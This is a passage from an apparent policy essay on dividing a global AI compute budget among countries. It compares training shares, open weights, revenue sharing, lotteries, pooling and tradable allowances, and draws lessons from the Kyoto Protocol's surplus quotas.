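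The best reason to share the right to train, rather than only the results, is that if a country's hospitals and tax offices come to rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to cut them off. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already all officially unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in January 2025. They add that a country that has planned around a promised benefit may be worse off after losing it than if nobody had offered it.

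But a country with a training share would still depend on foreign chips, and the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips use machines from the Dutch company ASML. A country that runs published models on its own chips, the safeguard mentioned in the last section, can still lose access to the next model. The risk of falling behind is therefore a better argument for training capacity than the risk of a sudden cut-off.

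Language and values provide another argument for sharing the right to train. Developers have tuned most leading models for English speakers, and the models can perform worse or show more bias in other languages. Dennis and colleagues think local developers may also build things that foreign companies would not, such as tools for regional diseases or for places with unreliable internet. The Odia example in the last section suggests that adapting a model to a language is usually cheap. It is less clear whether later training can fully replace the assumptions a model picks up from its original data. If it cannot, a group of countries that share a language has a good reason to want one large run of their own.

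A model that advises citizens on politics or law may also affect a country's public life more than the country's energy supply does. One could therefore reply to Caney that the right to shape such a model is like a vote, which nobody should have to exchange for money. I think this reply has some force, but it is a more direct argument for a say in how the common model behaves than for a separate allocation of FLOP.

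Building models also teaches skills. Reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India in 2022 stayed there, and interesting work at home might keep more of them. A government could create some of that work through small training runs and applications, without a frontier project. Skilled people also benefit the wider economy, so a country might reasonably want to train a model that is slightly worse than one it could download.

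Profits go mainly to the companies that own the models, and a country that only buys access pays those companies. A training share might let the country build a competitor, though it would still have to pay for the chips and engineers. The share could be more useful in bargaining, because the country could withhold it until others offered something in return, instead of relying on their generosity.

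A country could also violate another's treaty right to train, but this may be harder to do without other countries objecting. If the United States used Nigeria's training allowance, it would exceed its own, and China would have reason to object, whereas China would lose nothing if the United States stopped paying Nigeria a share of AI profits.

There is political demand to take part in AI development. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that nations first had to be able to join the global AI economy, and that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. China was using the event to offer poorer countries training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over how the world governs AI.

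### Open weights

If a treaty let a few projects train large models and required them to publish the weights, nobody could withdraw a published model, and local developers could adapt it. The treaty would have to account for the risk that published weights also reach people who want to misuse them.

It would probably set a delay between training and publication. The table shows how long that delay could be before a country would do better to train with its equal per-person share. It assumes that one project uses the whole 10²⁷ FLOP each year, and that the country uses its entire share on one run with the best current methods.

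| | Equal share (FLOP) | Break-even delay, sixfold yearly progress | Break-even delay, threefold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| European Union | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Nigeria | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Estonia | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.9 years | 8.0 years |

If projects published their models after six months, even India would get a better model by downloading one than by training one with its own share. After a delay of three years at the sixfold rate, India, the EU and Nigeria would all do better with their own shares, but Estonia would not. A country without the best methods could accept a longer delay and still do better by downloading.

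Without a treaty, companies decide whether and when to release their models. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged that the best open models were relatively close to the best closed ones, and that most of the world could use downloadable models near the frontier, but they doubted this would last if the market became less competitive. Negotiators should not assume that the gap will stay small, particularly if companies decide their strongest models are too dangerous or too valuable to release.

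A free model still needs chips to run it. The Nigerian clinic service would need about 210 H100s, which at $3 an hour would cost $5.5 million a year, or about two cents per person. If the model's reasoning were a hundred times longer, the cost would rise to about $550 million. Compute used to run the model for one person can't be used for another at the same time, so the duplication argument is no reason against dividing inference compute equally. A defender of equal shares could give up equal division of the training budget and still insist on it for inference.

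### Guaranteed access to a service

The owner could instead keep the weights and promise to answer requests from every country. It could then refuse dangerous requests and correct faults for everyone at once. It would also have to supply the chips to run the model, which would help countries with unreliable electricity.

Access to the results depends heavily on price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average yearly income in low-income countries. Prices for a given amount of text have been falling fast. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although Dennis and colleagues note that customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

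The owner could still withdraw the service or attach conditions, such as a ban on building competing models. A treaty could reduce that threat by requiring that a neutral country hold a copy of the weights and release it to users whose access was cut off for reasons the treaty did not allow. Those users would also need spare chips to run the copy in an emergency.

### A share of the revenue

Splitting a sum of money among ten people doesn't reduce what it can buy in total, so equal shares per person suit revenue much better than they suit training. Recipients could spend the money on AI or on clean water.

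Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise to share a large part of their profits once these pass a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies might agree while such profits still seem remote, but would have strong reasons to escape the promise later. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a nonprofit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to move away from that arrangement to attract investors.

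A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Its value would rise with that of the companies displacing workers, so it would partly insure against job losses. It would need to be very large, since paying everyone alive $100 a year would cost about $820 billion. Governments have a poor record of keeping much smaller promises. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

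Sharing revenue also gives recipients no influence over the models that affect them. Dennis and colleagues therefore count a role in governance among the things to share. They cite a UN review of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that only the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 countries took part in none. If one training run is to serve the whole world, those 118 countries have a claim to help decide what the model may refuse to do and when its owner may switch it off.

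## Training runs too large for a national share

A country with good reasons to train its own model may find its share of the budget too small. A good is indivisible if splitting it destroys most of its value, as splitting a kidney does. Carbon dioxide quotas divide easily, because a country with half the quota can burn about half the fuel and get about half the electricity. Compute for a frontier run may be harder to divide, because half of it produces a complete but weaker model, which people may not want if they can choose a better one.

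### What a national share would buy

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that the compute figure rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Unofficial guesses for some 2026 models exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

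One run of Grok 4's size would use half of the example budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, which is the equal per-person shares of about 4.1 billion people. China, India, the European Union and the United States could combine all their shares and still fall short by a ninth. The table compares equal shares with Grok 4 and with GPT-4, the 2023 model that Epoch AI puts at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The arithmetic in this section is our own.)

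| | Runs of GPT-4's size per year | Part of one run of Grok 4's size | Years of shares needed for one run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 9 | 36% | 2.8 |
| China | 8.5 | 34% | 2.9 |
| European Union | 2.8 | 11% | 9 |
| United States | 2 | 8% | 12.5 |
| Nigeria | 1.5 | 6% | 17 |
| Estonia | 0.008 | 0.03% | 3,100 |

Capability falls gradually as compute shrinks. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, halving the compute sets a model back by about five months of algorithmic progress. If each country used its whole share on one run, India would be about seven months behind a run of Grok 4's size, and the United States about 17 months. A seven-month lag would matter little to a tax office that wants a model to sort letters, but a company whose customers can switch to the leading model in an afternoon could lose most of them. Training is therefore indivisible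 mainly for countries that want to compete.

The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A country with a modest compute share and excellent engineers might occasionally train a better model than a rival with a larger share.

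Experiments make the problem worse. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, enough for 18 runs at Grok 4's cost. If the budget covered experiments, a research programme on that scale would need about nine years of the whole world's allowance.

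### Turns, savings and lotteries

The budget has room for two runs of Grok 4's size a year. If countries took turns in proportion to population, India would get a run about every three years and the United States one every twelve and a half. Over a century this would be as equal as dividing the FLOP, but some countries would have to wait longer than others for their first turn. Farmers who share an irrigation channel can wait a week and find the same water, but a country that waits ten years for a training run takes the same risk as one that waits for convergence.

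Negotiators could put the countries with the least compute first in the queue, provided those countries could hire someone to do the training. The queue would be long. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, though the first appeared only in February 2025. Even if each run used just 10²⁶ FLOP, the budget would allow only ten a year.

Saving lets each country choose when to start a large run. If nobody pooled or traded, the world would go almost three years without a run of Grok 4's size, and then India and China could each start one within weeks of the other. Saving also weakens a yearly limit, because if every country saved for ten years and then used everything at once, the world would perform 10²⁸ FLOP in one year, ten times the annual budget. Timing matters less for carbon, since a tonne does about the same damage whenever a country emits it. A compute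 treaty would need expiry dates for saved compute, or a limit on how much of it countries could use in one year.

A country could also spread a single run over several years, using each year's allowance as it arrived. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to companies training for longer. But a developer is largely committed to the methods available when a run starts. After 2.8 years of sixfold annual progress, new methods would do the same work with less than a hundredth of the compute, so India would do much better to save its allowance for one short run at the end.

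Saving up a national share for a large training run works only while the cap limits everyone else. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued outside the treaty, a frontier run would take 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP after two years, when India would have saved 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The usual philosophical defence of lotteries comes from John Broome, who argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several patients have equal claims to one kidney, it can't be divided among them, but a lottery can give each an equal chance, which Broome counts as partly satisfying the claim. He also points out that giving the kidney to nobody would be perfectly fair, because fairness only compares how well different people's claims are met. Leaving a training run undone is easier to defend than wasting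 a kidney, because it also avoids any danger the model might have posed.

If the treaty drew two winners a year, with each country's chance proportional to its population, then over ten years the United States would have a 56 percent chance of at least one run, India 98 percent and Estonia 0.3 percent. Every person would count equally in the draw, but Estonians would be much less likely to benefit than Indians, because a trained model can serve a whole country and Estonia is about a thousand times less likely than India to win any one draw.

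If a lottery for a large training run gave each of the 193 UN members one ticket, an Estonian and an Indian would have the same chance of living in the winning country. The average winner would have about 42 million people, compared with more than 500 million if the draw were weighted by population. Negotiators would have to choose between giving people equal chances and serving more people, unless the winner had to share its model with the other countries.

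A lottery has no waiting list, so nobody can complain that the order favours powerful countries. But the United States now has three-quarters of the world's compute, and its government is unlikely to accept a 4 percent chance in each draw. A winning country with no engineers would probably sell its right to the training run, but countries could sell their shares without a lottery.

### Pooling

Countries that pooled their shares could train immediately. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo led by Charles Martinet at Oxford, argues for joint training without assuming a global cap. It is aimed at "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing centres but could not stay at the frontier alone. Its economic argument against separate national models is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. The memo projects that the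 cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

Under a strict cap, the partners would need one another's shares of the budget more than one another's money or chips. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, using the world's entire yearly budget would cost about $1 billion, which Germany or Japan could afford alone. According to the memo, the G7 countries other than the United States have about 79,000 H100-equivalents. At half speed, those chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, more than the world budget, but the six countries' equal shares would allow only about 5.4 × 10²⁵, less than a twentieth of that.

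The partnership would therefore need a large population. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 760 million inhabitants, and their shares add up to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of what a training run the size of Grok 4's would need. If India joined, they would have a little over half, and India would supply two-thirds of their combined share. To reach the full amount, they would also have to add Indonesia and every country in Africa.

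European governments already share computing centres, and each country that helps pay for one receives time on it broadly in proportion to its contribution. JUPITER, a shared supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips. If those chips matched H100s, JUPITER could use up the EU's whole yearly share in about seven weeks. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by June 2026 the European Commission had received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest and nobody had started building. That delay is a disadvantage in the current AI race, but under the example budget Europe would have too few allowances to run even one such site at full capacity.

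The usual precedent for a joint AI laboratory is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small European countries, until governments paid for them together. CERN's members contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. If countries pooled their compute shares under the same voting rule, Estonia would have the same vote as India, which would contribute about a thousand times as much compute. Votes in proportion to compute shares would give India 36 percent of the votes on a run of Grok 4's size, and votes in proportion to money would give most of them to rich countries.

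The Oxford memo leaves the voting rule to the founding members. It warns that lengthy consensus procedures have slowed earlier joint projects, and suggests that governments oversee managers who are free to run the project. Belfield doubts that CERN is a good model, because frontier AI has far more military use than particle physics. He prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, which he compares to the F-35 fighter programme. He considers voting by consensus, one vote per state, or votes weighted by funding as at the World Bank, but expects that the American government would make the decisions in practice and consult the others.

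Countries that train a model together must decide who gets to use it. CERN publishes its results, so its members have little to divide. F-35 partners fall into three tiers based on how much they paid, and a partner's tier affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Under the Oxford memo's proposal, members could license the model equally or in proportion to their contributions, which can include money, chips, data or researchers. Allowances could also count as contributions, but members would then need to agree how many dollars an allowance is worth.

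Belfield describes two ways of giving members access to the model. The project could run it centrally and answer requests from every member, or it could send the weights to a licensed body in each country, under inspection, much as an enrichment plant sends uranium fuel to power stations. Central access protects the weights better against theft, but a member that holds them is in a much stronger position if the partnership breaks down.

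Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. While it was out, it had no say over the accelerators, but its physicists could still read the published results. If an AI project gave its members only central access, a country that left could lose the model altogether, and it could not recover the allowances it had already spent. If the country held the weights, it could keep using a model that the remaining members might consider too dangerous for it to have. The Oxford memo does not set terms for leaving.

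Belfield treats the threat of withdrawal as one of the allies' main protections, since the United States would have to keep most of them content. But in his account of the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada handed over research and some of their scientists, had no part in the decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. A country that contributes allowances should therefore settle the terms before the run begins, and ask for a copy of the weights or for a neutral holder to keep one.

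A country with allowances but no chips or engineers can bargain only by threatening to withdraw its allowances. If Nigeria withdrew from a run of Grok 4's size, the run would shrink by 6 percent. About two weeks of algorithmic progress would make up the loss, assuming algorithms become six times as efficient each year. Making up for India's withdrawal would take about three months. Africa's shares together are worth slightly more than India's, so African governments would have real influence if they negotiated as a bloc but very little individually. Their position would improve if two projects were competing for partners.

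The partners with engineers have a stronger threat, because without them there might be no model at all. The Oxford memo is optimistic about finding engineers outside the two leading countries. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people born in Canada or India who now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

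*The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and his co-authors, proposes a looser arrangement. Democracies would combine their building sites, electricity, capital and supply chains, without a formal organisation or a joint training run. Companies would still own the models, and a country that hosted a data centre would not automatically control what they trained there, though it could tax the owners, inspect the site and demand local partners. The Carnegie researchers think that a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's AI infrastructure could have some influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that infrastructure off. Allowances alone would not give Nigeria this influence, because the coalition would have no use for them.

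### Under a low run ceiling

A low ceiling on each run, combined with a budget for total compute, mostly solves the problem of size. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a country would need the equal shares of about 8.2 million people to train at the ceiling. India could do so 180 times a year, the United States 40 times and Nigeria 30 times. Estonia would have to save its shares for six years or pool them with its neighbours'. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would not help, because one run of that size would use the whole budget.

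A low ceiling would let new training runs fit within a national share, but the resulting models would not be competitive with those from before the treaty. Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a model trained at the ceiling would match Grok 4 after about three and a half years of progress, but the draft would also restrict research on algorithms.

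## Tradable allowances and surplus quotas

A country whose share is too small for the training run it wants can also sell that share. Sales would give countries without data centres some use for their entitlements. But poorly designed rules can create surplus quotas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some governments received quotas far above anything they would have emitted and could sell the difference.

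### Trade between two countries

Under cap and trade, a regulator fixes a total, issues allowances that add up to it, and lets the holders buy and sell them. Anyone who uses more than they hold pays a penalty.

Suppose a rich country and a poor country share a compute budget of 50 units and start with 25 each. The rich country would pay $100 for its first unit and the poor country $60, and each would pay a dollar less for every further unit. At 25 units each, another unit is worth about $75 to the rich country, while the poor country's last unit is worth only about $35 to it, so both gain if the poor country sells. They stop trading when an extra unit is worth $55 to both, which leaves the rich country with 45 units and the poor country with 5. If all 20 units sell at $55, the poor country receives $1,100 for units that were worth about $900 to it, and the rich country pays $1,100 for units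 worth about $1,300 to it.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. (The arithmetic in this section is our own unless a source is named.)

| Starting allowances, rich and poor | Use after trading | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 0 | 45 and 5 | Poor country pays $275 |
| 45 and 5 | 45 and 5 | None |
| 25 and 25 | 45 and 5 | Rich country pays $1,100 |
| 0 and 50 | 45 and 5 | Rich country pays $2,475 |

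When allowances can be traded, the initial allocation determines who gets paid, and willingness to pay determines who uses the compute. This separation holds only if transaction costs are low, no buyer or seller is big enough to move the price, and the payments don't change how much compute a poor country can afford. If its allowances were valuable enough to make it rich, it would keep more of them.

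### Kyoto's surplus

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialised countries a quota for 2008 to 2012, set as a percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990. But the Soviet economy had since collapsed, and by the time of the Kyoto conference Russian emissions were down by about a third and Ukrainian emissions by about half. Negotiators knew that both countries were getting far more than they needed, and critics called the surplus "hot air".

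Russia's quota for the five years was about 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and it emitted about 11 billion. Ukraine had a quota of 4.6 billion and emitted about 2 billion. Poland, Romania and other former communist countries held much of the rest of the surplus. As the period ended, carbon-market analysts put the total surplus at around 13 billion tonnes. In 2016 Igor Shishlov and two co-authors found from the final accounts that the participating countries had emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their quotas, or 12 billion over the five years. They attributed 2.2 billion a year of this to hot air.

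The sellers had trouble finding buyers. The United States had expected to buy heavily, but it rejected the treaty in 2001. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were 17 percent above it. Canada withdrew from the treaty instead of paying to cover the gap. Japan became the main buyer. In 2009 it agreed to buy allowances for 30 million tonnes from Ukraine and 40 million from the Czech Republic, while Spain, Austria and a few other countries made smaller purchases in eastern Europe. Russia sold almost nothing this way.

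Buyers were embarrassed to pay for emissions cuts that a recession had already caused, so sellers offered green investment schemes, in which they promised to spend the money on cutting emissions. The Czech government used Japanese money to help households insulate their homes. This did some good, but it would have offset the sale only if the projects had cut a tonne of emissions for every tonne sold. Allowances sold for around €10 a tonne, and insulation usually costs far more for each tonne it saves. The promises were also hard to enforce. Ukrainian prosecutors later accused a former prime minister of spending about €320 million from allowance sales on pensions, which she denied.

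Governments could also turn surplus allowances into credits by approving projects that were supposed to reduce emissions at home. Most of these credits came from Ukraine and Russia. In 2015, researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute judged that about three-quarters of the credits probably represented cuts that would have happened anyway. They estimated that the credits might have increased global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

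At Doha in 2012, governments agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, and restricted the use of surplus allowances from the first. A country could keep its old allowances only to cover its own emissions above its new quota. It could buy other countries' old surplus only up to 2 percent of its first-period quota, and Japan, the European Union, Australia, Norway and Switzerland promised not to buy any. Governments also agreed to cancel any part of a new quota that exceeded a country's average emissions from 2008 to 2010. Ukraine and Belarus objected because their economies were recovering and they wanted room to grow. Russia took no target for the second period, so its surplus of billions of tonnes had no further use.

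The European Union made a similar mistake in the carbon market it opened for companies in 2005. Governments had no reliable record of what each factory emitted, relied heavily on the companies' own estimates, and gave nearly all the allowances away. In April 2006 the first audited figures showed that companies had emitted about 4 percent less than their allowances covered. The price fell from about €30 to under €15 within weeks, and later almost to zero because companies could not save those allowances for emissions after 2007. A new surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2013 it exceeded a year of the market's covered emissions.

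The EU carbon market recovered because regulators withdrew allowances. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), says that emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 percent, partly because of the market and partly because renewable power became much cheaper. Any AI treaty would start with the problem the EU had in 2005, because no government has an audited record of how much compute its companies use.

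### Unused shares and hot air

In climate policy, "surplus" can mean either the unused part of a fair share or hot air. In both cases, a buyer uses allowances that would otherwise have gone unused, and cannot tell which kind they are. The important question is whether the quotas total less than the world would have used without a treaty.

Under the example budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, divided equally per person, India is entitled to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses about 10²⁵, so it can sell the remaining 1.7 × 10²⁶ to American companies. If the world would otherwise perform 10²⁸ FLOP, the budget still limits it to a tenth of that after the sale, and money moves from a rich country to a poorer one, as the scheme intended. If India let its unused share lapse, the world would compute even less, but a government that wanted this outcome could argue for a smaller budget instead.

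Now suppose that negotiators set quotas country by country. The United States would perform 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a treaty and accepts a quota of 5 × 10²⁶. A Gulf state gets a quota of 4 × 10²⁶ because it says it will build enormous data centres, but it builds only a few and uses 10²⁶. If the two countries could not trade, they would perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. But the United States buys 2.5 × 10²⁶ of the Gulf state's surplus and still performs 7.5 × 10²⁶. The total is then 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as with no treaty, and the treaty's only effect is that the United States pays the Gulf state.

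AI quotas could easily include surplus allowances, known as "hot air", because forecasts of compute growth differ so much. If negotiators set a quota two years ahead assuming compute will grow fourfold a year, and it grows only 2.2-fold a year, 70 percent of the quota is surplus. An overall cap can also be too loose to limit growth. At today's growth rate, nobody would need to pay for a permit under Plan A's fourfold limit.

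Surplus compute allowances that countries carried forward would also become more useful as algorithms improved, whereas an emissions allowance that Ukraine saved in 2010 still covered one tonne in 2015.

The Doha rules would be a bad remedy for AI. They cancelled any quota above a country's recent emissions. Nigeria's recent compute is close to zero, so the same rule would cancel almost all of its equal share, treating it like Russia's surplus. A safer method is to set a world total well below current use before dividing it. Even a large unused share would then not be hot air, because the total would still require a cut in world use.

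### Proposals for AI allowances

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, has proposed tradable permits for large training runs. A regulator would use compute and signs of capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for them in each period. Developers would need permits, measured in compute units, for these runs. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap, to make cheating cost more than compliance.

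The number of permits a run needs would depend on an independent assessment of its risk. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and assessors give the careful one a multiplier of 0.5 and the careless one a multiplier of 2. The careful developer needs permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the careless one for 2 × 10²⁶. If a permit costs as much as the chip time it covers, which is about $84 million for 10²⁶ FLOP at $3 per H100-hour, the careless developer pays $126 million more. It could profitably spend up to that amount on better safeguards to earn the lower multiplier.

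With risk weighting, governments divide risk-adjusted compute instead of raw compute. If every developer received a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would cover 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of actual computation. That is fine if the assessors who set the multipliers are right, but it makes them extremely powerful if they are wrong or biased.

Christoph would auction permits and spend the revenue on audits, evaluation centres and other safety work in countries that lack them. He mentions Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Those countries would receive services paid for by the auction, whereas under equal shares they would own the permits and could refuse to sell. He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers may split runs to stay under the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into surveillance.

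*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, covers only inference, because they think a cap on training would damage research. By their estimate OpenAI alone performs around 10²⁷ FLOP of inference a year, as much as the whole example budget. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's output, measured in FLOP. *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and *C* is an adjustment that regulators could lower for a company that used dirty energy or abused a monopoly. Suppose two companies each perform 100 FLOP, with *B* and *C* both at 1, so each gets 100 allowances. If one needs 0.8 units of power per FLOP and the other 1.2, the first has 20 allowances to sell and the second must buy 20.

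The proposal would give the allowances away because companies that had to buy them might move to a country without the rule. The proposal's term for this is "AI leakage", after carbon leakage in climate policy. A worldwide treaty would weaken this reason for free allocation, since companies would have fewer places to go. Free allocation also has a drawback, which the EU discovered when power companies raised their prices to reflect the market value of allowances they had received for free.

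Bornstein and Bedi also argue against giving every company the same allowance. They think it would be unfair for OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, to get no more than a small firm such as Harvey AI, and that OpenAI would probably have to limit how many users it served.

Their mathematical model gives the same result as the two-country example. A company gains from using *x* FLOP, at a decreasing rate that depends on a constant *k*, and pays *a* for each one. Without a scheme its best choice is

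*x* = (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

With allowances that trade at a price *b*, the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

If *k* is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computation, use falls by 29 percent. The company's allocation does not appear in the second formula because the allocation affects only how many allowances the company buys or sells.

But the model treats the allocation as fixed, while the formula increases it in proportion to the company's own use. If *r* is the benchmark divided by the company's own power per FLOP, the company receives *r* FLOP's worth of allowances for each FLOP it performs, so the price that discourages use falls from *b* to *b* × (1 − *r*). A company exactly at the benchmark has no reason to cut back, and one that beats it by a quarter would use 15 percent more compute than it would without the scheme. Basing allowances on a rolling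 average, as the EU does, would delay this effect but not remove it.

Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap and trade from credit programmes, in which total emissions can rise because efficient newcomers keep earning credits. Their own scheme has the same feature. It rewards efficiency, their main aim, but doesn't set a total that governments could divide.

### Auctions and dividends

In Plan A, governments auction permits for new robots and chips, and buyers may resell them. Webull, an investors' news feed, quotes the plan as giving most of the revenue to "all American adults" as a citizen's dividend. The payment starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

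The figure for 2032 is roughly consistent with the rest of the plan. The American cap that year is 80 million robots, and fourfold growth implies that about 60 million are new. At $200,000 a permit, robots alone would raise $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of some 267 million adults. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, McCluskey suspects that permits would cost more than $200,000 if the plan's other assumptions were right. He also thinks the dividend would make the slowdown easier for voters to accept.

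If governments divided the same $12 trillion equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $1,460, which is more than Nigeria's current output per person. According to a reader's comment on *Job-Less Utopia*, Plan A does pay people outside the United States, and it pays them less only because its planners thought this more plausible.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare ways of sharing income once AI can do all essential work. They expect software to be plentiful by then and nearly all income to go to the owners of scarce equipment, mainly chips and robots. Auctioning permits and paying out the proceeds works like a tax on that equipment combined with a basic income. They think it is harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies pay before they build.

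In Growiec and colleagues' model, the variance of incomes is proportional to (1 − *τ*)², where *τ* is the tax rate on equipment. If permits cost the owners half their income, the variance would fall to a quarter of its untaxed level. But the owners would still own all the equipment and would have reason to lobby for dividends that grew more slowly than profits. Growiec and colleagues think that giving everyone shares in the equipment would reduce inequality more reliably, as long as nobody could sell or accumulate those shares.

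A government with large debts might sell fifty years of its national compute allowances for cash, leaving its successors with nothing to sell. A treaty could prevent this by letting countries sell only the current year's allowances.

Their model also shows why a national dividend does little for countries behind the frontier. If foreigners own the chips and robots, the income leaves the country. Measured inequality at home may then fall, but only because the country is poorer. Dividing permits worldwide would give such a country something to sell, whereas Plan A's auctions mostly pay the citizens of whichever government holds the cap.

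### Who ends up with the compute

After trading, the richest buyers would again have most of the compute. If the United States started with an equal per-person share of the example budget and wanted to get back to its present 75 percent, it would have to buy 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP from other countries. Those countries would have more money, but the frontier laboratories would still be where they are now.

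With most goods, both sides gain from a voluntary trade, but compute may also give its holder power over others. In the two-country example, the poor country gained $200 by selling allowances, and the sale gave the rich country a 40-unit lead. If each unit of that lead cost the poor country more than $5 in lost markets or bargaining power, it would have been better off keeping its allowances.

A large country such as India could recognize this and refuse to sell. But if Estonia sells, it receives the whole payment, while India and everyone else share the harm from a stronger American lead. Every small country has the same incentive, so together they may sell an advantage they would have kept if they had decided jointly. They could also get a low price, since one country would account for most of the demand. Sellers under the Kyoto Protocol faced a weak market after their biggest customer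 left.

Governments could limit how many allowances a country may buy. During the Kyoto talks, the EU sought but did not get a numerical limit on how much of its emissions target a country could meet by buying allowances. For compute, capping each country's use at twice the equal share would hold the United States to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Limits would also reduce sellers' income. If the rich country in the example could use no more than 30 units, it would buy 5 instead of 20, and at the same price the poor country would earn $275 instead of $1,100. Countries should therefore oppose such limits if they mainly want income and support them if they mainly fear dependence.

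The danger from a training run depends on who carries it out, so the risk rises when a careful developer sells an allowance to a careless one, even though total compute stays the same. Pollution regulators face a similar problem when a factory's discharge does more harm in one part of a river than in another, and some American water-quality programmes make the buyer acquire two units for each one it discharges. Christoph's multipliers would do the same for developers, though a laboratory's carefulness is harder to measure than a river's chemistry.

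Through trade, a buyer can also combine many small allowances into one large run. If risk rises faster than compute, that run is more dangerous than the smaller runs it replaced combined, and a multiplier that depends only on the developer would not account for this. A market in compute would therefore need a limit on run size or a multiplier that rises with it. It might also need a list of approved buyers, which would keep some countries from bidding.

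### The moral objection

Days after the Kyoto conference, the philosopher Michael Sandel argued in the New York Times that it is immoral to buy the right to pollute. He thought trade would let rich countries avoid their obligations, for example if the United States bought credits from Russia, whose emissions had already fallen because its economy had shrunk. He also objected that a price removes the stigma from pollution. A hiker fined $100 for throwing a beer can into the Grand Canyon has still done something wrong, and treating the fine as a fee ignores that. Finally, he thought countries that pay others to make their cuts would lose the sense of shared sacrifice that cooperation needs.

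His complaint about Russia is right, but it concerns hot air, which governments can prevent by setting tighter quotas. Caney and the economist Cameron Hepburn replied to the broader objections in 2011. They argued that emitting carbon dioxide, unlike littering the canyon, is not wrong in itself, since everybody has to emit some. It becomes wrong when people together emit more than is safe or when someone takes more than a fair share. If the cap is safe and the allocation fair, they see nothing wrong with one person paying to emit more while another emits less.

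Caney and Hepburn's reply is weaker for a risk budget. Under a cap of 1 percent risk a year, every allowance permits some danger, and a company that buys another country's allowance is paying to endanger people who have not agreed to it and may receive none of the money. Sharing the proceeds among everyone exposed would help, since the sellers would then include the people at risk. A compute cap low enough to prevent dangerous systems would fit their argument much better.

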